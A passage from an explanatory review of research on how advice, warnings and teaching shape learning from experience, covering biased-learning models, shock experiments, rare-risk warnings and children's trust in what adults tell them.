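Suppose that C wins 70% of the time, while D and F each win 30%. Two learners both have α = 0.1 and β = 5, and both start with every value at 0.5. The first has a learning bias that doubles the effect of wins on D and halves the effect of losses (k = m = 2). Its value for D stops drifting when the average pull of wins equals the average pull of losses:

0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × 0.05 × Q

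which gives Q = 0.63. This learner has come to believe that D wins more than twice as often as it does. The second learner has a decision bias of ρ = 0.33. It learns the correct value of 0.30 but adds 0.33 when it chooses, which also comes to 0.63.

Suppose the experimenter admits after training that the claim about D was false. The second learner loses its bias immediately. The first also stops distorting new outcomes, but its stored value is still wrong.

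| Probability of choosing D | Learning bias | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|
| Over C, before any feedback | 50% | 84% |
| Over C, after long training | 41% | 41% |
| Over F, after long training | 84% | 84% |
| Over C, just after the retraction | 41% | 12% |
| Over F, just after the retraction | 84% | 50% |

A researcher who saw only the choices made after long training could not tell the two learners apart. Their choices in the first trials and after the retraction would differ, and so would their answers if asked how often D wins.

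Participants in Tardiff and colleagues' study favoured D from the start and slowly moved away from it. This resembles the decision bias more than the learning bias, which produces no preference before the first outcome. But a raised starting value also produces an early preference that fades, and someone could have both this and a learning bias.

### Why the studies disagree

Each research group fitted several models to its participants' choices and tested which one described those choices best, accounting for each model's number of adjustable parameters.

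Doll and colleagues (2009) and Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, both favoured the learning bias because of results from the test phase. In both studies, a model of an ordinary learner with no bias fitted the training choices best, even though the false claim clearly affected those choices.

Also in 2009, Biele reached a different answer in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning*. Some participants in two experiments received good or bad advice before choosing repeatedly among several options. Of six models, the one with an outcome bonus did best. It correctly predicted an odd sequence in which people followed the advice, explored the alternatives, and then returned to the recommended option. Changing the recommended option's starting value would not bring them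 back, because the effect wears off.

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, repeated the comparison with 21 people in a brain scanner. Participants chose 168 times among four decks of cards, two identical good ones and two identical bad ones, after receiving a written recommendation from someone who had already played. They chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and the identical deck 21.5% of the time, and the gap lasted throughout the experiment. By one statistical criterion, a model with only the outcome bonus fit about as well as a model that combined it with a raised starting value. By another, the combined model fit best. Removing the bonus from the combined model hurt the fit more than removing the raised starting value.

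Tardiff and colleagues introduced the decision bias model and found that it outperformed the unbiased learner, the learning bias and Bayesian hypothesis testing in both training and test. They estimated that it best described 82% of participants at test but only 40% in training, where Bayesian hypothesis testing best described 36%. To decide between these two models in training, they showed that ρ correlated much more strongly with people's accuracy on CD (−0.66) than φ did (−0.23). This is fairly weak evidence, since they had estimated both parameters from choices that included the CD trials.

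The margin over the learning bias also depends on how one counts parameters. Tardiff and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds 2 points for every parameter fitted to every participant. Lower scores are better. The learning bias model had one more parameter than the decision bias model, which cost it 206 points across 103 people:

| Phase | Lead of the decision bias | Due to the extra parameter | Due to better fit |
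|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 234 | 206 | 28 |
| Test | 322 | 206 | 116 |

Bolenz and colleagues represent the learning bias with a single number that multiplies the effect of wins and divides the effect of losses. That version would avoid the extra penalty, but it is a special case of the larger model and so could not fit better. It would still score at least 28 points worse than the decision bias in training and 116 points worse at test. The decision bias therefore has a real advantage at test and a slight one in training.

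The studies reached different conclusions partly because they compared different models. Doll and colleagues could not have chosen the decision bias model in 2009 because it did not exist yet. Their main alternative to the learning bias was Bayesian hypothesis testing, which compares D with a fixed value of 0.5 instead of with the other symbol on the screen. That makes it a poor model of the test phase, where D appears in new pairings. Tardiff and colleagues did not test an outcome bonus or an altered starting value. None of these studies fitted all five models to the same choices.

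The tasks also differed. A win-or-lose symbol task gives little information per trial, and a recommendation from a fellow participant may affect people differently than a statement from the experimenter. Tardiff and colleagues see no reason why people couldn't have both the learning bias and the decision bias, but they expect that a model containing both would be hard to fit, because the two can produce nearly the same choices.

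### Genes and brain stimulation

Some researchers have studied the brain to find out whether advice biases learning or choice. In one account of the learning bias, the prefrontal cortex, which stores the advice, distorts learning in the striatum, a deeper region that learns from rewards. In the rival account, the striatum learns accurately, but something overrides that learning when the person chooses.

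Doll, Hutchison and Frank took saliva samples from more than 70 participants (Brown University, 2011). A variant of the COMT gene, which affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, predicted how long people kept following the advice. Variants of two genes that act in the striatum predicted how much the advice distorted their learning.

Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated the COMT result. The difference in training disappeared when they grouped participants as the earlier study had, but reappeared when they separated out the 15 people with two copies of the relevant variant. The most striking result came from only seven people, who also carried a particular version of a second dopamine gene and all chose D over F every time.

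They also passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex. Current in one direction made participants slower to move away from the false advice between the first and second blocks of training, but had no effect later or at test. Of the sixteen comparisons involving stimulation in their main analysis, this was the only one with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such result in sixteen comparisons.

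Research on schizophrenia, which alters dopamine in both regions, has not settled the matter either. A study of 48 patients and 38 healthy people found that the false claim influenced patients less. Frydecka and colleagues later tested 102 patients and 120 healthy people and found no difference in the claim's influence, though the healthy participants overcame it faster.

### Hints that change from game to game

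Participants in all these experiments received only one piece of advice. Su and colleagues instead gave people a new hint in each of 15 short games, so that each person could receive both good and bad hints in one session.

They recruited 63 people online, two of whom did not finish. Each game had five arms and allowed 20 choices, and the hint stayed on the screen throughout. In the game described earlier, whose misleading hint ranked a poor arm above a good one, the helpful hints included:

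- a statement that named the best arm;
- a statement that the best arm was worth the sum of three others;
- a statement about the range of the arms' values.

In games without a hint, Su and colleagues asked participants to write one for another player. Participants earned $15 an hour plus a bonus of up to $3 based on their points.

People found the best arm most often with a helpful hint, less often with no hint, and least often with a misleading one. They also improved over the course of the games with misleading hints. This recovery looks much faster than in the symbol task, but the games were easier. An arm's payoffs had a standard deviation of only about 3 points, while the average payoffs of neighbouring arms were at least 10 points apart, so one try was nearly enough to tell a good arm from a bad one. In the symbol task, a loss on D was weak evidence, because even the best symbol sometimes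 lost.

People who learned from the most helpful hint which arm was best usually chose it first, but then spent the next five to seven choices trying the others. The Bayesian learner, which treats such a hint as certain, picked the best arm on nearly every trial. Su and colleagues interpret this exploration as evidence that people want experience to confirm what they hear. That would be sensible in this experiment, since some of the hints were false.

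A second comparison complicates this explanation. Su and colleagues also ran Centaur, a language model further trained on records of psychological experiments to predict people's choices. Centaur predicted the same detour, even though it played each game separately and so had no earlier false hints to learn from. People may simply like to try every arm once, whatever they are told.

To measure how far each model's choices were from people's, Su and colleagues correlated how often people and the model chose each arm on each trial and subtracted the correlation from 1. A score of 0 means identical patterns.

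| Hint | Centaur | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Helpful | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Misleading | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The Bayesian learner differed from people as much without a hint as with a helpful one, and only misleading hints increased the mismatch. Most of the mismatch therefore has nothing to do with language and probably reflects how people explore. Su and colleagues ran the Bayesian learner with default settings and did not fit it to the participants, so these scores cannot show whether people gave the hints too much or too little weight. To find out, they would have to estimate γ, the weight on the hint, for each person. Centaur's predictions are much closer to people's choices, but they do not explain why people choose as they do.

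### Is it irrational to keep following false advice?

Doll, Hutchison and Frank describe their participants as "overly influenced" by what they heard, but the participants arguably had good reason to believe it. Experimenters know how their own tasks work and usually describe them truthfully. In the version by Frydecka and colleagues, participants had to repeat the false claim correctly before they could begin. The advice in the card experiment by Biele and colleagues also deserved trust. The researchers truthfully told participants that the adviser had played the same game and would earn more if the participant did well, and 16 of the 21 participants received good advice.

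Trust can explain why people start by choosing D, but not why they keep choosing it for so long. By the last block of training, a typical participant in the study by Tardiff and colleagues had tried D about 35 times. In the earlier worked example, a speaker promises that an option pays off 80% of the time, but it pays off only 30% of the time. After 35 typical outcomes with those payoffs, an ideal learner would still believe the promise only if it had started out thinking that the speaker makes fewer than one false statement in 700 million, which is more trust than anyone has reason to place in an experimenter.

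The participants may have stopped believing the claim and gone on choosing D anyway. Tardiff and colleagues paid everyone $20 regardless of performance, so the only consequence of a wrong choice was the word "incorrect" on the screen. A participant who suspected that the experimenter wanted to see D chosen could choose it without losing money. Even someone who wanted to do well could use the advice to break the tie between D and F. The choices of D over the better symbols A and E are harder to explain, but they also cost participants no money.

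Other findings count against the explanation that people's behaviour is entirely sensible. In one of the experiments with computerised informants, for example, people learned from the 50% informant, which trust cannot justify. In a version of the symbol task, children and adolescents relied more on their own outcomes than adults did, and moved away from false advice without needing it explained to them.

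Biele and colleagues also tested whether the outcome bonus changes as people learn how good the advice is. Models in which the bonus grew after good advice and shrank after bad advice did not describe the choices clearly better than a model with a constant bonus. But only five participants received bad advice, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a loss of trust in a bad adviser.

A better defence is that a general readiness to believe instructions might be worth having, even if it leads people to choose badly at slot machines. Michael Frank, one of the researchers behind the symbol task, pointed out in a Brown University news release that advice is often right and that some facts, such as "Danger: high voltage", are dangerous to learn by experience.

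To quantify this idea, Biele and colleagues simulated learners in a game with four options and 100 trials, comparing learners who had an outcome bonus with learners who had an altered starting value. When half of the advice was good, learners with the outcome bonus earned more in most conditions. They earned less only when the options were hard to tell apart and the bonus was so large that a bad option looked better than a good one.

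Part of the advantage comes from the choice rule. Under softmax, even a learner with accurate values sometimes picks a worse option, and inflating the best option's value makes this less frequent. Another part comes from how Biele and colleagues defined the rival model. Its starting value was proportional to the number of trials, so in a game of 100 trials a modest setting of 0.1 gave the recommended option a starting value of ten times the average payoff. A learner that starts with such a high expectation takes a long time to recover from bad advice. The simulations therefore show that a constant bonus can help a learner that chooses by softmax, but they do not show that it is better than sensible trust in a speaker of uncertain reliability, because they did not include that comparison.

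An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing what happens between training and test. If correct choices were paid, people would lose money by choosing D just to please the experimenter. Telling them that the claim about D was a mistake would remove any reason to trust it. If people still chose D over F about five times in six, the false claim would have altered the values they had learned, and withdrawing it would not be enough to reverse the change.

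## Experiments on danger: threats, warnings and rare events

The participants who kept choosing the falsely recommended symbol lost almost nothing. Guidance matters more when mistakes cause harm, because a person who learns about a danger only from experience has to suffer it at least once. Experimenters cannot expose volunteers to deadly hazards, so they study warnings using mild electric shocks and small losses of money.

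### Announcing that a threat has moved

In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) tested how quickly words can move fear from one thing to another. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw photographs of two angry men, one at a time. In each block of 20 trials, a shock to the wrist followed one face on about a third of its appearances and never followed the other. The faces swapped roles after each block, three times in all. Participants had set the shocks themselves to a level that was "annoying, aversive, and unpleasant but not quite painful".

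The experimenters told 30 participants the initial chances of a shock and announced each swap. Another 38 had to learn both the chances and the swaps from the shocks. After each announcement, both faces appeared at least twice before the next shock, so any change in those trials came from the announcement alone.

Atlas and colleagues measured fear by skin conductance, which rises when the skin sweats. Both groups responded more strongly to whichever face was currently dangerous, but the difference between the faces was larger in the group that heard the announcements. That group's responses reversed immediately after an announcement, before any shock had confirmed it.

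The main analyses cover only the 40 of 68 participants, 20 in each group, who had learned to respond more to the dangerous face by the end of the first block. Skin responses in the full sample showed the same pattern more weakly.

To describe the effect of the announcements, Atlas and colleagues modified the Rescorla–Wagner model. This is the rule that the ice cream customer used, with learning rate α, but V is now how strongly the person expects a shock from a face, and an outcome counts as 1 if a shock comes and 0 if not. The new parameter, ρ, sets how far the expectations for the two faces change places at an announcement. They swap completely if ρ = 1 and stay as they were if ρ = 0. A simple way to write this for faces A and B is

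new V(A) = (1 − ρ) × old V(A) + ρ × old V(B)

with the same formula for B after exchanging the letters.

| Group | α | ρ, one value for the group | ρ, average of individual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the announcements | 0.061 | 0.943 | 0.69 |
| Heard nothing | 0.042 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose that both expectations start at 0 and face A then appears 12 times, with a shock on a third of them. With the first group's values, the person ends up expecting 0.18 from A on average and 0 from B. An announcement immediately changes these to 0.01 and 0.17. With the second group's values, the person would need about 15 trials after the swap, including about three more shocks, to expect more from B than from A, and the faces would swap again five trials later.

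The group value of 0.943 makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Individual values averaged 0.69 and varied widely, so some people's expectations apparently moved only part of the way. Noise in the skin measurements could explain some of the spread.

In this model, an announcement rewrites the stored values once, and learning then proceeds as usual. Its effect therefore resembles the altered starting value more than the learning bias or the decision bias. But skin conductance measures only the final response, so a person who kept the old values and overrode them after each announcement would also have a ρ close to 1.

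### What brain scans add

Atlas and colleagues used the model to calculate two time courses of expected shock, one that reversed with the announcements and one that changed only with the shocks. They then looked for brain regions whose activity followed either one.

In the group that heard the announcements, the striatum and a region at the front of the brain that includes the orbitofrontal cortex followed the history that flipped. The striatum became more active as the expected shock grew, and the frontal region became less active. The amygdala, a deep brain structure that helps detect threats, followed the history of shocks, as it did in the group that heard nothing. Telling people that a threat has gone may therefore calm some of their reactions to it, while others change only with experience. Atlas and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why experience is so important in treating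 anxiety.

The evidence for this split is uneven. In the direct comparison, the amygdala followed the shocks more closely than the announcements (p = 0.019), but only parts of the striatum followed the announcements more closely than the shocks. The frontal region followed the announcements significantly more closely only when the analysis included all 30 people who heard them. A simpler analysis compared the trials just before and after each announcement. It found that part of the right amygdala had a response that did not flip, but it did not find such a response in the amygdala as a whole.

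The choice of pictures may also have mattered, because earlier research found that words are less effective at removing a learned fear of angry faces than other learned fears. However, the amygdala can respond to a threat that people have only been told about, and damage to the left amygdala weakens the body's reaction to such a threat.

Other researchers have used brain scans to study where advice acts. In *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill distinguish three proposals. In all three, the prefrontal cortex holds the instruction, but it either biases the brain's learning signals, weakens them or overrides them. Biasing the signals corresponds to the learning bias, and overriding them corresponds to the decision bias.

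In 2011 Jian Li, Mauricio Delgado and Elizabeth Phelps reported a result that looks like attenuation. People who knew the odds of reward chose better, and the outcomes of their choices produced weaker responses in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These weaker responses were associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep rules in mind. Similarly, Atlas and colleagues found that people whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded most to the announcements also showed the largest flips in parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex.

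However, a weaker response to outcomes has more than one explanation. People who already know the odds have less to learn from each outcome, so their response might shrink even if nothing suppressed it. The instructions were also true, so a person who followed them would have made much the same choices as a person who followed the outcomes.

In 2020, Prentis and colleagues published the design and predictions, but no results, for a test with a false instruction. Participants learn the values of six new items after being wrongly told that one of them is valuable. Between rounds of learning, they make a visual judgement unrelated to value while a scanner records activity in their visual cortex. Prentis and colleagues expect items of similar value to produce increasingly similar patterns there. If the instruction biases learning, the pattern for the item wrongly described as valuable should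 become more like the patterns for the valuable items. If it attenuates learning, that pattern should change slowly. If it only overrides the choice, the pattern should change as it does for any other low-value item.

In the shock experiment, the expected shock, the prediction error and the *associability* of a face (how quickly a learner should revise its expectations about it) all rise and fall nearly together, so even in clear results, a brain region that follows one will appear to follow all three. Atlas and colleagues think the amygdala may track associability, which a learner might only be able to get from experience. Scans also cannot show whether a region causes behaviour or merely reflects it. To find out, experimenters have to change the region's activity. Tardiff and colleagues tried this with weak electric current, but it had little effect.

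### Why a safe record proves little

Shocks on a third of trials are hard to miss, but many real dangers are rare. If a hazard has a 1-in-50 chance of occurring on each try, the chance of not encountering it in 20 tries is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Risk per try | No harm in 20 tries | No harm in 50 tries | No harm in 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 36% | 5% |
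| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 95% | 86% |

A learner would need 149 tries to have a 95% chance of meeting the 1-in-50 hazard at least once. If the hazard is deadly, meeting it teaches the learner nothing useful, and the only people left to describe their experience are those who never met it.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed how much people's choices depend on whether they read the odds or learn from experience. They gave 100 students in Israel pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others could press two unmarked buttons to see sample outcomes, for free and as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

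One pair offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of the 25 who sampled the options. Psychologists call such differences the *description–experience gap*. People who read about rare events choose as if those events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience choose as if they were less likely.

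The students typically took about 15 samples, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. This happens because a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare outcomes than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, they will see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it less often and 323 more often. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

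Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap, as *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that they do, because people don't see enough rare events. Others believe that people also give too little weight to the ones they see. The answer affects the remedy, because a longer or shared record of accidents would correct a sampling error but would do less for people who discount the accidents already on the record.

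One way to narrow the gap is to let people with different kinds of knowledge decide together. In the experiments in *When Experience Meets Description*, one member of each pair learned about a gamble from a description and the other from experience. The pairs compromised, and their joint choices were closer to the normative standard than individuals' choices were.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

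People often hear about a danger only after they have taken the risk many times without harm. An ideal learner would reach the same belief whether a warning came before or after 50 safe outcomes. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether the order affects people.

Barron and colleagues had participants choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky one usually paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $15. Some participants read a warning that stated this probability before their first choice. The others read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the start. The researchers compared the two groups' last 50 choices, when everyone had both the warning and some experience.

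In the first experiment, people who read the warning late chose the risky button more often than those who read it early, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hot stove effect might have contributed, because participants who avoided the risky button did not see it repeatedly pay 13 cents. The second experiment removed this possibility by showing participants, after every choice, what both buttons would have paid. People still took the risk on 80% of trials after a late warning and 53% after an early one. In the third experiment, where participants did not learn of any $15 loss until the end, the figures were 71% and 46%. The differences in the second and third experiments were about 0.76 and 0.68 standard deviations.

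Habit explains part of the difference. Participants tended to repeat their recent choices, so those who had pressed the risky button throughout the first half kept pressing it for a while after the warning. This effect had mostly faded 25 trials later. But among participants with the same recent choices, those who had read the warning late were still about 7 percentage points more likely to take the risk, and the tendency to repeat choices widened this gap to about 20 points.

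In the fourth experiment, participants watched 50 outcomes from each button before making any choices. Some read the warning before watching and others after, so everyone had read it before their first choice. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference, and even those who read it before watching took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning reduces later risk-taking only if it comes when people are making decisions. Sixty participants may have been too few to detect a modest effect of timing, but 77% is well above the 44% to 53% among people who read the warning early in the other experiments.

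Participants who ignored the warning were not necessarily making a mistake, because the risky button pays more on average. Over 50 trials, it pays $1.50 more than the safe one if nothing goes wrong, with about a 5% chance of losing $15 at least once. To find out what people would choose with full information, Barron and colleagues gave another 50 participants a complete description of both buttons and asked them to decide on 100 plays in advance. These participants chose the risky button only about a quarter of the time. Early warnings therefore brought people closer to the choice they would have made with full information, and repeatedly winning 13 cents moved them away from it.

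### Labels that contradict experience

The warning about the $15 loss was true, and almost nobody saw anything that contradicted it. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016) studied descriptions that people could see were wrong.

In their first experiment, 172 people recruited online chose between a button that gave 2 points for certain and a risky one that gave a chance of 5 points. In the main comparisons they made 100 choices, and after each one they saw how many points each button had given. The risky button had a true label, a false one or none. The instructions mentioned that results might differ from the labels. The table gives the share of risky choices in the last 20 trials.

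| Actual chance of 5 points | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 80% (label: 20%) |
| 20% | 16% | 21% | 31% (label: 80%) |

By this stage most people followed their experience, but the false labels still had some effect. The 20% label, in effect a false warning, raised the share of trials on which people avoided the better option from 10% to 20%. The hot stove effect cannot explain why the warning lasted, because people could see what the option they avoided would have brought. Outside the laboratory, people who heed a false warning usually don't see this, so such warnings probably last longer.

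False labels had less effect when following them meant giving up more points. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues raised the prize to 6 points with an actual chance of 80%, which made the risky button much better than the safe one. A label of 40% reduced risky choices at first, but by the last 20 trials people chose the risky button about 97% of the time whatever the label.

In the third experiment, the risky button paid 4 points half the time, which made the two buttons equally good on average. The label varied among 240 people, 40 for each version:

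| Label on the risky button | Risky choices in the last 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (true) | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |
| None | 50% |

The label of 1% discouraged people less than the label of 25%, which was closer to the truth. The label of 99% also seemed to discourage them less than the label of 75%, but this difference could have been due to chance. Designers who exaggerate a risk to get attention may therefore weaken the warning, at least when people can see for themselves that it is wrong.

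After the labels had disappeared, participants also estimated how often the risky button had paid. Their estimates rose with the probability on the label, although everyone had seen the button pay 50% of the time. This is evidence against a pure decision bias, in which people learn the values correctly and the label biases only their choices. It is not decisive, because participants who were unsure may have relied on the number they remembered from the label.

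Weiss-Cohen and colleagues modelled the choices by calculating one value from the label and another from experience:

combined value = ξ × value from the label + (1 − ξ) × value from experience

In the simplest version, the weight ξ stayed fixed at 0.23. Suppose a button gives 5 points 20% of the time but is labeled 80%. Ignoring some adjustments in the full model, the button's value is 1 based on experience and 4 based on the label, so its combined value is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 4 = 1.69. That is still below the safe button's 2, but close enough to make mistakes more common.

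In a second version, ξ was the probability that the label was currently true. It started at 1 and settled between 0.15 and 0.30, and it was lower for implausible labels. It stopped falling because the model allows for the possibility that a label that has been false so far has just become true. An ideal learner's trust in a plainly false statement would keep falling towards zero. This version fitted the data only slightly better than a fixed weight, scoring 2% lower on a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters. Both did much better than a model that ignored the labels. The labels also stayed on the buttons throughout, which may have kept reminding people of them.

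True labels made little difference in these simple games, where people could quickly learn the odds on their own. *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2018) used a harder task. Participants drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks lost an average of 25 points per card, and the other two gained 25. One of the losing decks was attractive because nine cards in ten won 100 points, but the rest lost 1,150 each.

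People who could read descriptions of the decks' contents drew from the good decks 74% of the time, compared with 56% for people who relied on experience, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with shuffled cards, the figures were 75% and 54%. The descriptions still helped in the last 20 draws, after everyone had had time to learn. They also reduced switching between decks by about two fifths, so people spent less time exploring the bad decks. In a third experiment, the benefit shrank when the task became too complicated to describe briefly.

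### From small losses to real dangers

Experience outside the laboratory seems to weaken warnings too. Barron and colleagues give the example of cisapride, a stomach drug that had about five million American users by 1995, when the Food and Drug Administration ordered a prominent warning about its dangers. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among repeat patients. Conzola writes in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* that people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings.

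Neither finding shows that safe experience caused the difference. People who kept taking cisapride may have needed it more than new patients did, and Conzola notes that how familiar people feel with a product does not closely match their actual experience with it. The experiments with the $15 loss randomly assigned people to early or late warnings, so they provide better evidence of cause, but about a much smaller danger.

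Together, these studies suggest that a warning works best if people hear it just as they begin making decisions about the risk, and if the stated danger is believable. Warnings are most useful for dangers that people are slow to learn about from experience, such as rare disasters. In those cases, people who are warned late weigh the warning against a long run of safe outcomes. A drug company or health authority that waits until it is certain of a danger therefore loses some of the warning's effect on people already used to the product. But warning people on weak evidence would mean more false warnings, and the false labels kept some people away from the better option even when they could see its results.

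These effects may differ in size when the danger is serious. A participant who lost $15 would still have left with some money, and the experimenters had promised that the shocks would not be painful. Someone who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 might well refuse the same chance of dying. But real warnings may be easier to dismiss, because they seldom state an exact probability and people may doubt the motives of whoever issued them.

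The experiments also provide little evidence about people who come to harm. In the first two experiments with the $15 loss, Barron and colleagues excluded the few participants who saw it happen. Warnings have reduced players' deaths in video games. Researchers can use these games to study what people do after a disaster, but only because players can start again.

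## Teaching experiments: incomplete and conflicting testimony

In most of the choice experiments, participants read guidance as a line of text on a screen and could only guess who had written it and why. A learner who meets the teacher has more information. A child can often tell whether an adult knows a toy well, is guessing or has to rush off, and each of these affects how much the child can infer from what the adult says and leaves out. Psychologists have studied this mainly with preschoolers, who depend heavily on what adults tell them and have had little time to learn which adults to believe.

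### What a lesson leaves out

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues built a toy from coloured plastic pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face reversed. In a science museum, 85 children aged four and five played with the toy one at a time.

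Four groups of children saw different things before they played. The first group got a lesson, in which the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", made the toy squeak, and did it again. The second got the same lesson, but the experimenter then remembered something she had to write down and broke off. The third saw her make the toy squeak as if by accident and repeat it in surprise, and the fourth saw no squeak. All the children then heard the same invitation to play and figure out how the toy worked.

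| What the child saw first | Time playing | Different actions tried | Play time spent on the squeak | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| A lesson that broke off | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An accident | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The children who got the full lesson tried less and found less. They had already tried fewer things in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain the difference. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the lesson with the other conditions combined, so the evidence that it differed from any single one is weaker. Children who saw the accident, for example, played only 14 seconds longer than those who got the lesson.

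To explain the result, Bonawitz and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which the teacher and the learner reason about each other. The teacher tends to choose whichever demonstration would do most to convince the learner of the truth:

P(demonstration | truth) ∝ learner's belief in the truth after that demonstration

Suppose a simpler toy has a yellow part and a blue part, each with a 0.5 probability of doing something. A child sees an adult make the yellow part squeak. If the adult did this by accident, the probability that the blue part works is still 0.5.

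If it was a lesson, the child can consider what the teacher would have done had both parts worked. Showing only one part would have left the child 50% sure of the truth, while showing both would have made the child certain. A teacher who chooses among the three possible demonstrations in proportion to how sure each would make the child shows yellow alone a quarter of the time. Had only the yellow part worked, the teacher could have shown nothing else, so the probability that the blue part works is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. A teacher who expects the child to reason this way has even more reason to show both parts when both work, and a child who allows for that arrives at 0.125. Each further round of reasoning brings the probability closer to zero.

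The inference depends on the teacher knowing the whole toy. A teacher who knows only about the yellow part will show it alone whether or not the blue part works, so her not showing the blue part isn't evidence that it doesn't work. If the child thinks she is equally likely to know the whole toy or just the yellow part, the child's probability that the blue part works rises from 0.2 to 0.38. An interruption also weakens the inference, because the teacher might have gone on to show the blue part.

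The children seem to have made these allowances, since they explored widely after the accident and after the interrupted lesson. Those who got the full lesson reasoned just as well but reached a false conclusion, because the experimenter had deliberately withheld three functions. The same thing can happen without deception when a teacher knows one function, wrongly believes it is the only one, and so gives a lesson that looks complete.

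Children also draw conclusions from lessons meant for someone else. In a second experiment with 64 children, those who overheard the experimenter teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teach their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that teachers fit a lesson to what the pupil knows, and that a child can assume that another child, but not a parent, knows about as much as they do. They acknowledge that the children may instead have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, although both groups learned the squeak equally well.

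*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* qualifies this result with an experiment in which preschoolers played with another toy that had four functions. Teaching led them to spend more time on the target function, but they tried and found fewer things only when the adult had also demonstrated that function beforehand. A lesson may therefore do little to narrow exploration unless the teacher also shows the answer.

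To limit the harm, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting children explore before the lesson starts. Wording also matters, since children copy a pointless step more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it", according to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*. But no lesson can include functions that nobody has discovered, so even a teacher who knows everything known about a toy may discourage children from finding something new.

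### When words contradict what children saw

Children have to learn to trust what they are told over their own memory. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) report that 23-month-olds who heard that an object had moved still searched where they had last seen it, while 30-month-olds searched where the speaker said it was. Trusting the speaker works better if the object really has moved.

The same habit makes them easy to mislead. In *Dealing with conflicting information*, Ma and Ganea (2010) had an adult hide a toy while a child watched, and then say that it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen the adult put it, but most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was. Three-year-olds disregarded the false statement, however, after they had found a toy by relying on what they saw, or had seen the adult be wrong just once.

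At 30 months, toddlers repeatedly believe a speaker who contradicts something they have just watched, even when they would gain by ignoring the speaker. But they are more sceptical if they can see that the statement is false as the speaker makes it, or if they have already gathered evidence for their own belief. In this last respect they resemble the adults who discounted a warning about a $15 loss after 50 safe choices, although that warning was true.

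Some three-year-olds keep believing what an adult tells them even after it has repeatedly proved false. In an experiment by Jaswal, Croft, Setia and Cole, an adult misled children about where a sticker was, either by naming the wrong place or by marking it with an arrow. Both groups began by looking in the wrong place. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, while those who heard the false statement kept believing it. One explanation is that young children trust speech more than unfamiliar signals. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers another, in which children still trust the adult but decide that the arrow must mean something else, such as "not here". They cannot reinterpret a familiar sentence so easily.

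Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) found that three-year-olds mistrust a speaker who has made one error, while four-year-olds keep track of how often each speaker errs. This is hard to reconcile with the sticker experiment, in which children kept believing an adult's false statements. The number of speakers may matter, because a child with two speakers can ignore one and still rely on the other, but the children looking for the sticker had only one adult to listen to.

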